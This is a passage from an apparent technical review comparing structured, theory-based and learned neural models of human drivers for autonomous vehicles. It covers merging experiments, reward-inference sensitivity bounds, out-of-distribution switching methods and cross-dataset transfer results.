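The network escaped this trap only with the idealized data, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the structured model. According to the paper's text, the network eventually performed as well, but according to a figure caption, the robot still let the driver pass first on average. Model-free learning, using PPO, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed far worse than the others. That comparison is less fair, because the other methods had a model of how the cars move and could plan ahead during the drive, while PPO had to find a very precise maneuver by adding random noise to its actions.

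A less idealized form of exploration could also work. The robot could sometimes try a merge that its model predicts will go badly. Some of these attempts would fail, but in a simulator the robot would only lose points.

### Eight drivers who break the theory

So far the structured model had the advantage of correct assumptions about the driver, because the researchers had built the driver to match the model. They then altered the driver in eight ways.

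| Altered driver | Change |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars outside a double cone with an angle of 45 degrees |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles slightly toward the driver's lane |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Nonisotropic distance | Minds a car ahead or behind more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | Has half the original limits on acceleration and turning |
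| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the halved limits, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to get in front of the robot instead of avoiding it |

In one test, both models learned from the altered driver, but the structured model kept its original theory, which was now wrong. The network had idealized data where possible. In every case, the robot did better at first with the structured model. With enough data, the network caught up with the structured model in most cases but didn't overtake it.

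Swamy and colleagues warn against reading this result as strong support for the structured model. The model predicts that the aggressive driver will slow down more than they do, and this error helps because the robot plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose that cutting in front of this driver loses 3 points over the next five steps and gains 8 later. With an accurate prediction, the planner counts only the loss of 3, so the robot waits. With the false prediction, it calculates a small gain, so the robot merges and ends up 5 points ahead. More accurate predictions would have led to a worse result, so the reward in this experiment does not show which model predicted better. The researchers expect that in general the network would do better, given enough data of the right kind.

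A second test, closer to the situation of a robot in a new place, applied models trained on the original driver to the altered drivers without any new data. The structured model transferred better to the myopic, bounded, panicking and aggressive drivers, and to the one with the obstructed view. Both models did about as well as before with the lane-predicting and blind-spot-protective drivers, because those two drivers behave much like the original.

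The first three cases are weaker evidence than they seem because those alterations make the driver slower. Merging in front of a slower driver is easier, so a robot that assumed everyone would give way would also have done well. The slower driver gave the network unfamiliar inputs, and the network's predictions got worse. The experiment shows that a robot can still plan well using a theory that is wrong about the driver. But it covers one road layout and one version of the theory, and all nine drivers are programs. Real people may depart from the theory in ways nobody thought to simulate.

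### Better predictions and better driving

Other driving research has found a weak connection between accurate prediction and good driving. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) tested a planner called PDM-Closed in 1,118 scenarios based on real driving. With its simplest prediction, that every other road user would continue at the same velocity, the planner scored 92.84. Perfect predictions raised the score to only 93.80. In 80 harder scenarios, with jaywalkers and heavy traffic, they raised it from 42.52 to 46.96. With no predictions, the scores fell to 41.07 and 15.74. So this planner needed predictions but gained little from better ones. However, perfect predictions are possible only when the surrounding traffic ignores the car, so the comparison leaves out the car's influence on other drivers, which matters in merging.

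*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a closer connection. The study trained a series of prediction models with increasing computing power, then adapted each one to plan for the car itself. Driving failures fell as computing power rose, and the paper concludes that prediction accuracy can be a good proxy for driving performance. Earlier studies that found no such relationship had compared different kinds of model, whereas this one compared larger and smaller versions of the same kind. It also used the same network for prediction and planning, so the planner could use what the predictor had learned. Neither condition holds for a choice between a structured model and a cloned one.

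A human model can also be used to train simulated cars, and the most realistic model is not always the best one to train with. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars among eight kinds of artificial driver. Three followed traffic rules with parameters fitted to recordings from German motorways, three were neural networks trained on the same recordings, and two moved at random. The rule-based drivers almost never crashed. The simplest network, a behavior clone, had a crash rate of 63%, although its speeds, accelerations and following distances matched the real drivers' more closely on average than any other model's. A measure that compares overall distributions can miss the few seconds when a driver fails to brake.

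Cars trained among the crash-prone networks still coped well with rule-based drivers. Against one rule-based type, the car trained with that same type scored 26.9, and cars trained with five of the other types scored higher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reckless drivers provide harder practice. But recklessness alone was not enough, because the random drivers crashed even more and were poor training partners. No measure of realism reliably predicted the best partner in both this task and a second one, where a robot takes an object from a person's hand. The overall driving scores are averages over all eight kinds of test driver, so they favor cars used to recklessness. It is unknown whether those cars would do better among real people.

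### How a wrong theory distorts the inferred reward

Inferring what people want with inverse reinforcement learning requires an assumption about how they plan. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person on a grid with one reward nearby and another farther away. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so they go to the nearby reward without considering the other. Under a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality, this choice implies that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. In the paper's tests on random decision problems and a driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferred rewards far more than irrationality did when the model accounted for it.

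No theory of human behavior is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the theory can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. When actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing their behavior only at the exact actions that appear in the recordings, and a real person is unlikely to differ from the model in just those places.

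They also proved a more reassuring result. Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the model assumes. Then, under a condition explained below,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the right-hand side averages it over the situations that the person meets. The constant $c$ is larger when a small change in the weights greatly changes how well they explain the behavior. If $c = 0.5$ and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the weights are typically off by no more than about 0.2.

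The condition is that each action's log probability must be a strongly concave function of the weights. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Many natural biases meet the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

For particular biases the guarantee can be very weak. If a person has false beliefs about what their actions lead to, the divergence is at most

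$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $\Delta_P$ the size of the error in the beliefs, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 80,000. The bound then says almost nothing about someone who plans far ahead, even if their beliefs are nearly correct.

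The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues simulated people in grid worlds who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control, and people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, who misjudged the controls or were still learning. They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. Many did not allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer where the landing pad was. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward human play, the inferred location became more accurate, with no sudden large errors. However, the model of human play was a behavior clone of all ten players combined, so the test smoothed out differences between them.

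Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this because it assumes that the recordings point to a single reward. When very different rewards explain the behavior almost equally well, $c$ is close to zero and their bound also permits very large errors.

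Neither result guarantees good predictions in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the weights because, as they point out, no general bound on later performance is possible without knowing something about the new environment, and some environments amplify small errors. For example, a driver who looks only one step ahead brakes late. A model that assumes the driver plans five steps ahead will infer that the driver hardly minds a near miss. On the road where the model was fitted, the errors in the assumed planning and the inferred preference roughly cancel, so the predictions are good. On a slow street, where looking one step ahead is enough, the driver keeps a normal distance, but the model wrongly predicts a close pass.

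### Tests with real participants

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested people with the controller on which Swamy and colleagues had based their structured model. Twenty drivers, working in pairs and wearing virtual-reality headsets, each completed 40 merges. They believed their partner always drove the other car, but the controller drove it in half of the merges. The researchers had adjusted the controller's reward weights to suit the simulator.

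Merges had similar outcomes with the automated car and with another person. About 3% of merges with the automated car ended in a collision, compared with about 1% between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. People joining from the ramp went in front of the automated car less often than in front of a person. They also spent more time looking at it and felt safe less often. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colors behaved differently, and one said the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". The controller could therefore merge among real people, though the study did not measure whether its predictions about them were correct.

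The model also assumes that people will respond to the next merge as they did to the last one. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a car that used the same kind of model and tried to slow the human driver down. The researchers showed participants a score for making progress and avoiding crashes, and gave the car the same score as the human reward, so it did not have to infer what people wanted. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel. Each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

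At first the car got many participants to give way. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often, and those at the wheel traveled significantly farther in the same time. The drivers had practiced alone until they reached expert scores, so general improvement at driving is unlikely to explain the change. They had learned what the car would do. The robot itself causes this model shift, so no number of recordings of first encounters would reveal it.

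Sagheb and colleagues then built a car that keeps track of how a driver currently responds and how those responses may change. They compared it with the original car and with one that added random noise to its actions, in a study where 20 people completed 180 trials each. Only the new car kept influencing drivers across 30 encounters in each setting. Drivers also found it the hardest of the three to predict.

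Updating a model during repeated encounters also helped in a smaller test. In *AToM* (2025), ten people each met a robot at a doorway 20 times while the robot revised its estimate of how they would behave. In the two cases the paper describes in detail, the robot moved more and more efficiently during the rounds in which the person always went first or always gave way. None of these experiments with people included a robot that planned with a neural network trained on human driving, so they show where the structured model falls short but not that a cloned model would do better.

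## Real drivers on roads missing from the training data

The drivers in the merging study were programs, but Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) used recordings of real drivers. Their paper, *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, compares a neural network with a planning-based predictor. No robot acted on the predictions, so the study measures only their accuracy. The researchers also asked whether a robot could use the network on familiar roads and switch to the planning-based predictor elsewhere.

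The recordings come from INTERACTION, a public dataset of traffic at places such as roundabouts. Each example lasts 40 time steps. The predictors receive the first 10 and predict where one car goes in the other 30.

### The network and the planner

The network is recurrent, meaning it processes each car's past positions one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Pooling layers then combine the summaries of nearby cars, so the prediction for one car can depend on how the others move. For each future step, the network outputs a likely position and a measure of uncertainty.

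The planner assumes that drivers try to keep a cost $C$ low. This is the Boltzmann formula with a cost in place of a reward:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp(-\beta\, C), \qquad C = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots$$

Each $f$ measures something a driver might dislike: straying from the speed limit, keeping an unusual gap to the car in front, accelerating, driving jerkily, being close to other cars, and being far from a short-term goal such as the next stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights $\theta$ from the recordings. Because the best path depends on where the other cars go, the planner predicts the farthest car's path first and works inward to the car of interest.

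Both predictors also receive the driver's reference path, the line along the road that the driver is following. At a roundabout, this path includes the exit the driver will take. The planner always keeps to the path, while the network only receives it as one more input.

Sun and colleagues score predictions by average distance error (ADE), the distance between the predicted position $\hat p_t$ and the actual position $p_t$, averaged over the $T$ predicted steps:

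$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert$$

If a prediction is off by 0.1 m at the first step, 0.2 m at the second and so on up to 3 m at the thirtieth, its ADE is 1.55 m. The average can therefore look small even when the final position is wrong by the width of a lane.

### A new exit, new maps and noisy positions

The study changed the data in three ways. The errors below are in meters, and "familiar" means new examples from the same source as the training data.

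| Change | Network, familiar | Network, changed | Planner, familiar | Planner, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen roundabout exits | 0.527 | 2.965 | 0.721 | 0.80 |
| Unseen maps | 0.367 | 1.691 | 0.822 | 1.063 |
| Noisy observations | 0.356 | 7.086 | 0.819 | 1.043 |

In the first experiment, the predictors were trained on 1,948 examples in which every driver left the roundabout by the same exit, then tested on examples that included the other exits. The network often predicted a sharp turn toward the training exit or a path through obstacles. Its inputs included the correct reference path, but because the exit never varied in training, the data did little to teach the network to use that input. The travel times in the station example posed the same problem.

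The second experiment used 39,764 examples from all the exits and tested the predictors on other maps. The network's error was still 4.6 times as high on the new maps as on familiar ones, while the planner's was 1.29 times as high. Sun and colleagues caution that a new map mostly means a new arrangement of lanes and cars, because each prediction covers only 30 steps along a known path.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained the predictors on all the maps, then added random errors to the observed positions. The network's error rose twentyfold. The planner misjudged cars' speed and direction, and in one example predicted that a car would go much slower than it did. This experiment tests the effect of unreliable sensors, not how well the predictors handle people in a new place, and training the network on noisy positions might have prevented much of the increase in its error.

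Although the planner was more stable, its error on familiar data was between 37% and 130% higher than the network's. Some recordings had the wrong reference path, which the planner followed. In other cases it predicted unnatural movements, either because its cost function left out something drivers care about or because its search stopped at a poor solution. The network's worst errors on familiar roads involved cars that were stopped or barely moving, which it predicted would drive on. The planner handled these cases well because its cost function included stop signs and collisions.

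### Four ways to decide when to switch

A predictor that switches between the network and the planner can be more accurate than either one alone. Suppose the network is off by 0.4 m on half of the unfamiliar examples and by 5 m on the other half, while the planner is always off by 0.8 m. The network's average error is then 2.7 m, but choosing the better of the two each time gives an average of 0.6 m. It is hard to tell which half an example belongs to before the driver has moved.

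Sun and colleagues tried four methods. These are the results for the roundabout:

| Method | Error, familiar exit (m) | Error, new exits (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.527 | 2.965 |
| Planner only | 0.721 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.546 | 1.270 |
| Generative model of the inputs | 0.519 | 0.912 |
| Classifier of bad predictions | 0.538 | 0.680 |
| Watching the driver for 5 steps | 0.489 | 0.824 |
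| Watching the driver for 30 steps | 0.418 | 0.616 |

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task. The researchers trained five with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and switched to the planner when their predicted final positions were far apart. The five networks often made the same wrong prediction, probably because the training procedure pushed them toward similar rules, even though they could have learned different ones that also fit the training data. The result also depended on how the researchers measured disagreement.

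The generative model learns to produce artificial driving histories, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. At test time, the discriminator is used to check whether a new history resembles the training data. It missed many failures because the histories often did resemble the training data. For example, a driver about to take a new exit may have driven like everyone else up to that point.

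To build the classifier, the researchers labeled each of the network's predictions on the training data as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the mean. They then trained another network to recognize bad predictions from the scene, the history and the predicted path. The classifier does not assess whether a situation is new. Sun and colleagues suggest that it works because some mistakes have recognizable features, such as a path that leaves the road or passes a stop sign without stopping. These features indicate a mistake at any exit, so the classifier can learn them from a few failures on familiar roads. It would still miss a prediction that is wrong but plausible.

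The last method compares the network's prediction with what the driver does next. After 30 steps it identified every failure, but by then the predicted period was over. Its 0.616 m is therefore better read as an estimate of what near-perfect switching could achieve. The classifier came close to that figure without waiting to see what the driver did. After 5 steps, the last method did slightly worse than the planner alone.

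The study also reports how often each method correctly classified the network's error as large or not, but these percentages are less informative than the errors in meters. At most a fifth of any set of errors can be more than two standard deviations above their mean, so with that cutoff a method that never switched would be right on at least 80% of the training data. On the new exits, the ensemble was right 83% of the time and the classifier 85%, yet the ensemble's average error was nearly twice the classifier's, because a missed failure can add several meters of error.

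The classifier also did well on the new maps, with an error of 0.742 m compared with 0.937 m for the ensemble. With noisy observations, its error was 1.059 m, slightly worse than the planner's 1.043 m, because the network was wrong too often for its predictions to help much.

### When nobody supplies the route

The planner had more help in these tests than it would have on the road, where a robot does not know which exit the driver ahead will take. The reference path came from the recording, and the planner's design made full use of it. Sun and colleagues say they removed the need to predict drivers' intentions and that both predictors were very basic. They expected better networks to reduce the errors but not to solve the problem of unfamiliar situations.

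Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, ran a test without the route. Their network used a transformer, the more recent design behind most large motion predictors, and was trained only on driving in Boston. Their structured predictor scored possible paths against a ranked list of traffic rules, with avoiding collisions at the top, and turned the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. In Boston, the network's ADE was 0.47 m and the structured predictor's was 1.30 m. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, the network's ADE rose to 0.88 m and the structured predictor's was 1.21 m. As in the earlier study, only the network got worse, but this time it remained more accurate than the structured predictor.

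The missing route is only part of the explanation. In a separate test, both models received the route and planned for the robot's own car, and the network still matched the human driver's path more closely in the new city (0.76 m versus 1.08 m). The rule-based model had also learned no weights from human drivers, unlike Sun and colleagues' planner. The newer network also had some structure of its own, because it chose among candidate paths that a car could physically follow and then adjusted them. The two studies can't show which of these differences mattered most.

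The rules still helped keep predicted paths on the road. In Singapore, 0.90% of the network's paths left the road, compared with 0.01% of the rule-based ones. RuleFuser combines the two by treating the rules as a number of imaginary past observations. The network adds its own observations, and more of them when the scene resembles its training data. Suppose the rules contribute 100 observations, 80 of them for turning left, and the network contributes 900, 90 of them for turning left. The combined probability of a left turn is then 170/1,000, or 17%. If the scene is unfamiliar and the network contributes only 100, 10 of them for turning left, the probability is 90/200, or 45%. In Singapore, the combined predictor had an error of 0.92 m, slightly worse than the network's, but only 0.51% of its paths left the road.

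Hand-written rules can also fail on new roads that they don't anticipate. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners for the robot's own car in five new cities. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the previous section, scored 92.84 on the established benchmark but 48.07 in the new cities, ranging from 27 to 78 by city. Replaying the human drivers' recorded routes scored 90.71, so the roads themselves were manageable. Rule-based planners tended to fail by making too little progress, while imitation-based ones more often drove unsafely. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, start from the premise that learned planners generalize better than rule-based ones, the opposite of Sun and colleagues' premise.

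### Later ways of noticing a failure

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) identifies deciding when and how to switch between methods as a central challenge for hybrid predictors. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues extended the idea behind the classifier by training a router to choose between a transformer and the simple rule that a car will keep its current velocity. The router learned from the transformer's poor predictions early in training as well as its better later ones, so it had many more mistakes to learn from.

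The researchers trained models on one driving dataset and tested them on another. The errors here are for the best of up to six predicted paths, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Method | Waymo to Argoverse (m) | Argoverse to Waymo (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity only | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switching by ensemble disagreement | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Switching by learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |

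The router was the most accurate in both directions, and the ensemble again did worse than the better of its two parts. But the router did badly in a later comparison by Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. Its errors were 3.66 m and 3.12 m on two pairs of datasets, while no other method's error exceeded 1.82 m. Zong and colleagues suggest that the router could not judge unfamiliar roads. Another likely cause is that it offered a single path each time, while the other methods had six attempts. One of the measures adds a penalty when a predictor gives its best path a probability below 1, and the router's score was the same with and without this penalty, as it would be if it offered only one path.

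Ensembles can work for the more limited purpose of detecting unusual behavior. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a calibrated ensemble detected a pedestrian behaving adversarially. The robot then stopped relying on the learned prediction and avoided every place the pedestrian could reach. This fallback does not require an accurate prediction, but it makes the robot very cautious, so it suits rare emergencies better than routine use in a new city.

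Watching what drivers do has also become more practical. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) keeps a running estimate of whether a network or a rule-based predictor better fits the driver being observed. It mixes in a little of the initial estimate at every step so that it can recover if the driver's behavior changes, but it starts afresh with each driver. *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) carries over each predictor's weight from one prediction to the next, so what the system learns from one driver helps with later ones. It combined networks trained in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas with a rule-based predictor. In Pittsburgh, the mixture had a lower displacement error than any of its members. On a very different dataset, from the company Lyft, the networks did poorly, and the mixture soon relied on the rule-based predictor.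 But the method needs observations from the new place, so it can't help with the first drivers observed there.

The delay also depends on how a system detects that its errors have become too large. Guo and Su (2026) point out in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* that a failing network's predictions often still look plausible and its stated uncertainty does not rise, so they monitor the prediction errors themselves. The classic approach adds up how far each error exceeds an allowance for normal error. Suppose the allowance is 1 m and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3 m. Errors of 1.5 m then trigger it after six steps, but a single error of 4 m triggers it at once. A lower limit would catch failures sooner but cause more false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*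 (Guo and Su, 2025) adapts this approach to traffic and adjusts the limits to current conditions, because errors are normally larger in some conditions than in others. This method reduced both delays and false alarms, and the 2026 method adds mathematical guarantees on both.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a network on movements that have already happened. The network predicts the last five steps of a trajectory, and a score measures how strongly the result would change the network's final layer if training continued. In simulated merging, this score and simpler methods both separated safe episodes from collisions almost perfectly. The score outperformed the simpler methods in more complex settings.

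### Building the structure into the network

Several recent predictors put a theory inside the network instead of switching to a separate model. *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to assign a reward to each square of a grid laid over the road. A planner samples routes that tend to collect high rewards, and another network turns them into smooth paths. GoIRL scored 1.695 on the main measure of the Argoverse benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 1.682 for the best purely learned predictor in the comparison. A planning-based predictor can therefore be nearly as accurate as the best networks on familiar data, although Sun and colleagues' planner was not.

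Pei and colleagues tested GoIRL on a changed road by marking part of an intersection as blocked. GoIRL's predictions went around the blockage, while those of a supervised network with the same information about drivable areas did not. But the researchers show only a few example pictures and report no error rates. GoIRL's reward also comes from a flexible network, so Laidlaw and Dragan's warning about overly flexible rewards applies. GoIRL may have handled the blockage because it represents a blocked square the same way as an off-road square, and off-road squares were common in its training data. A police officer waving cars through a red light would be a harder test.

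Zong and colleagues build in a theory of cars and leave drivers' goals to the network. With $v$ for speed and $\phi$ for the direction in which the car points, its position changes as

$$\dot x = v\cos\phi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\phi$$

The network learns how quickly $v$ and $\phi$ change, so this part of the model can't make a car slide sideways. Training also replaces half of the network's map features with random numbers and penalizes the network if its prediction changes, which discourages it from relying on local details.

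They trained on Pittsburgh and tested on Boston and Singapore, again scoring the best of six paths. The error was 0.897 m, 13% lower than the 1.036 m of the best network without these additions. When they trained on Waymo data, which covers six cities, and tested on four others, the error was 0.720 m, 3% lower than the other network's 0.745 m. The Waymo sample was only about 40% larger than the Pittsburgh data, so the variety of its roads may have done more than its size to narrow the gap, although the test data differed too.

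## Motion predictors tested on a different driving dataset

The network that failed at unfamiliar roundabout exits had been trained on fewer than 2,000 examples. Modern motion predictors are trained on hundreds of thousands. Public competitions rank them on secret test scenes, but these come from the same cars, sensors and mapmakers as the training scenes, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well a predictor would do elsewhere.

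A group at the automotive supplier Continental and the Free University of Berlin trained predictors on one American dataset and tested them on another, to find out whether small built-in assumptions help even if those assumptions include no theory of what drivers want. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on the larger Waymo Open Motion dataset in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2 in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*. Yao (2026) updated both tests in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*.

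An Argoverse 2 scene has 5 seconds of past movement and 6 seconds to predict, while a Waymo scene has 1.1 seconds and 8 seconds, respectively. The researchers gave the predictors 5 seconds of past movement from both datasets and scored their predictions for the next 4.1 seconds. They also removed map details that only one dataset had, and scored predictions for one road user per scene. This left 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo.

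### Curves instead of points

The smallest predictor, Everything Polynomial (EP), has about 345,000 parameters. Its competitors, Forecast-MAE and QCNet, have about 1.9 million and 7.6 million. Both competitors handle a path as a sequence of points, ten per second. EP instead describes each coordinate of a future path as a polynomial in time:

$$x(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2 + \dots + a_6 t^6$$

EP describes a six-second path with seven numbers for $x$ and seven for $y$ instead of 120 coordinates. The network predicts a car's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead, which together with the current position determine the whole curve. EP also converts past movements and lanes into polynomials before the network receives them.

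A curve of this kind can't jump half a meter sideways and back within a fifth of a second, as a sequence of points can. This restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on real driving. Yao fitted such curves to eight-second vehicle paths from Waymo with average errors of 3.7 cm along the direction of travel and 1.6 cm sideways. Using these curves means assuming that people and vehicles move smoothly, but it doesn't require any assumption about where a driver is going.

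The second assumption concerns the point of view used to describe the scene. Forecast-MAE describes the whole scene from the position and heading of the one road user whose prediction is scored. QCNet describes it from each road user's own position, so a left turn has the same description wherever it happens. In training, Forecast-MAE predicts six possible paths for the scored road user and one for each of the others, while QCNet predicts six for every road user and weights all errors equally. Of the two versions of EP, EP-F follows Forecast-MAE in both viewpoint and training, and EP-Q follows QCNet.

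### Results in both directions

The table gives the average distance error in meters for each model's single most likely path.

| Model | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.823 | 1.659 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.889 | 1.614 |
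| EP-F | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.826 | 1.524 |
| EP-Q | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.821 | 1.464 |

The larger networks, Forecast-MAE and QCNet, were still much less accurate when tested on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2. Forecast-MAE's error rose by 76% and QCNet's by 46%, while EP-F's rose by 22% and EP-Q's fell by 2%. By this measure, EP-Q was the least accurate of the four on Argoverse 2 but the most accurate on Waymo. But when each model could predict six paths and only the best one counted, QCNet remained slightly ahead on Waymo, with an error of 0.516 m compared with EP-Q's 0.530 m.

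The polynomials themselves seem to help EP transfer, because its small size does not explain its advantage. In the 2024 paper, Yao and colleagues shrank the two competitors to 313,000 and 413,000 parameters, and EP still transferred better.

The effect of the viewpoint is harder to judge, because EP-Q and QCNet also learn equally from everyone in the scene. When the researchers trained QCNet only on the scored road users but kept its many viewpoints, its error rose by 63% on Waymo, close to the 62% rise for Forecast-MAE under the same restriction. This suggests that QCNet usually transfers better mainly because it learns from more people, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

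Mirroring the training scenes added variety by making every left turn also appear as a right turn, but it did not help EP-F overall. The model's error fell from 1.08 m to 1.06 m on Argoverse 2 and rose from 1.32 m to 1.35 m on Waymo. These differences are small, but mirroring an American street also makes cars drive on the left, which neither dataset contains.

In the opposite direction, every model did badly, with errors rising by 102% for QCNet, 85% for EP-F, 82% for Forecast-MAE and 78% for EP-Q. EP-Q was again the most accurate on the new dataset, this time with six predicted paths as well as with one. The polynomials helped EP-F much less than before.

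### Why more training data did not seem to help

Yao and colleagues had expected the larger dataset to produce better transfer. One of their two explanations for why it didn't is that their common format made Waymo easier. Waymo's creators had favored road users who were about to turn, brake or do something else that is hard to predict. The common format gives models five seconds of history instead of 1.1, so part of the maneuver is already over when the prediction starts. Models trained on these easier scenes may be unprepared for Argoverse 2.

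To check this, the researchers compared each movement over 4.1 seconds with movement at constant velocity. A car that keeps traveling at 10 m/s would cover 41 m in that time and score (1, 0). If it covers only 20.5 m straight ahead, it scores (0.5, 0). The Waymo scores were closer to (1, 0) with the longer history, so the format made Waymo easier. But the check did not include Argoverse 2, so it can't show which of the two datasets is now harder.

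The other explanation is noise in the data. Yao estimated that the recorded distance to a vehicle 20 m away is typically off by 6.2 cm in Argoverse 2 and 2.7 cm in Waymo. Polynomials smooth out such errors, which may help a model trained on noisy data and tested on clean data, but may help less when only the test data are noisy. Yao later added a third possibility, that all the models used training settings chosen for Argoverse 2.

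Judging from the table, the two directions differ less than the percentages imply. The 78% compares EP-Q's errors on two different sets of scenes, and Argoverse 2 is the harder set for EP-Q. Its error is 1.161 m when trained and tested on Argoverse 2, which is 0.340 m more than when trained and tested on Waymo. That difference accounts for over half of the 0.643 m rise from Waymo to Argoverse 2, and changing datasets adds the other 0.303 m. In the opposite direction, changing datasets adds 0.318 m (1.139 compared with 0.821), but EP-Q's error still falls slightly, from 1.161 m to 1.139 m, because Waymo is easier.

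By this measure, EP-Q transfers about equally well in both directions, while EP-F and Forecast-MAE transfer somewhat better from Waymo, the larger dataset. Only QCNet transfers worse from Waymo, and it was also the one whose inputs the researchers had to cut to fit in memory when training there. The subtraction is approximate because the models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds ahead and those trained on Waymo only 4.1. EP-Q was also weak on Argoverse 2 to begin with. When EP-Q is trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, its error is 62% above that of QCNet trained on Argoverse 2. In the opposite direction, its error is only 39% above that of the best model trained on Waymo.

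The proposed explanations remain untested. Researchers could test them by adding noise to the Waymo recordings before training, matching the two datasets for difficulty, or choosing new training settings for each dataset. Yao leaves these experiments to future work, partly because tuning every model on both datasets would take a lot of computing power.

### Different recordings or different drivers

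Both datasets come from American cities, so much of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with how people drive. Waymo's lanes are longer and more curved because its mapmakers divided the roads differently. Waymo stores points all along a straight lane, whereas Argoverse 2 stores only the two ends. The datasets also differ in how they track vehicles and which ones they select for prediction. Even identical driving at the same junction would therefore give a network different inputs in the two datasets.

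EP removes some of these differences before training by representing a straight lane as the same curve, however many points the map contains. The two datasets describe roads so differently that EP's polynomials take up 40.8% as much space as the original points in Argoverse 2 and 8.7% as much in Waymo. EP's success may therefore owe more to a common format than to better extrapolation of human behavior. Yao notes that the format gives the model no information about barriers, construction layouts, turn signals or pedestrians' posture, any of which could matter on an unfamiliar street.

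A fairer test of predicting people would change the place but keep the equipment and map format the same. The comparison of Boston and Singapore in the previous section comes closer to this. The network's error still nearly doubled, but the roads and the side of driving changed as well as the drivers. The opposite test would record the same junction with two systems, so any loss of accuracy would come from the recordings alone. Without such tests, a cross-dataset score helps engineers judge how well a predictor will work with someone else's data, but it is weak evidence about whether people behave differently.

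### Smooth paths and goals in other predictors

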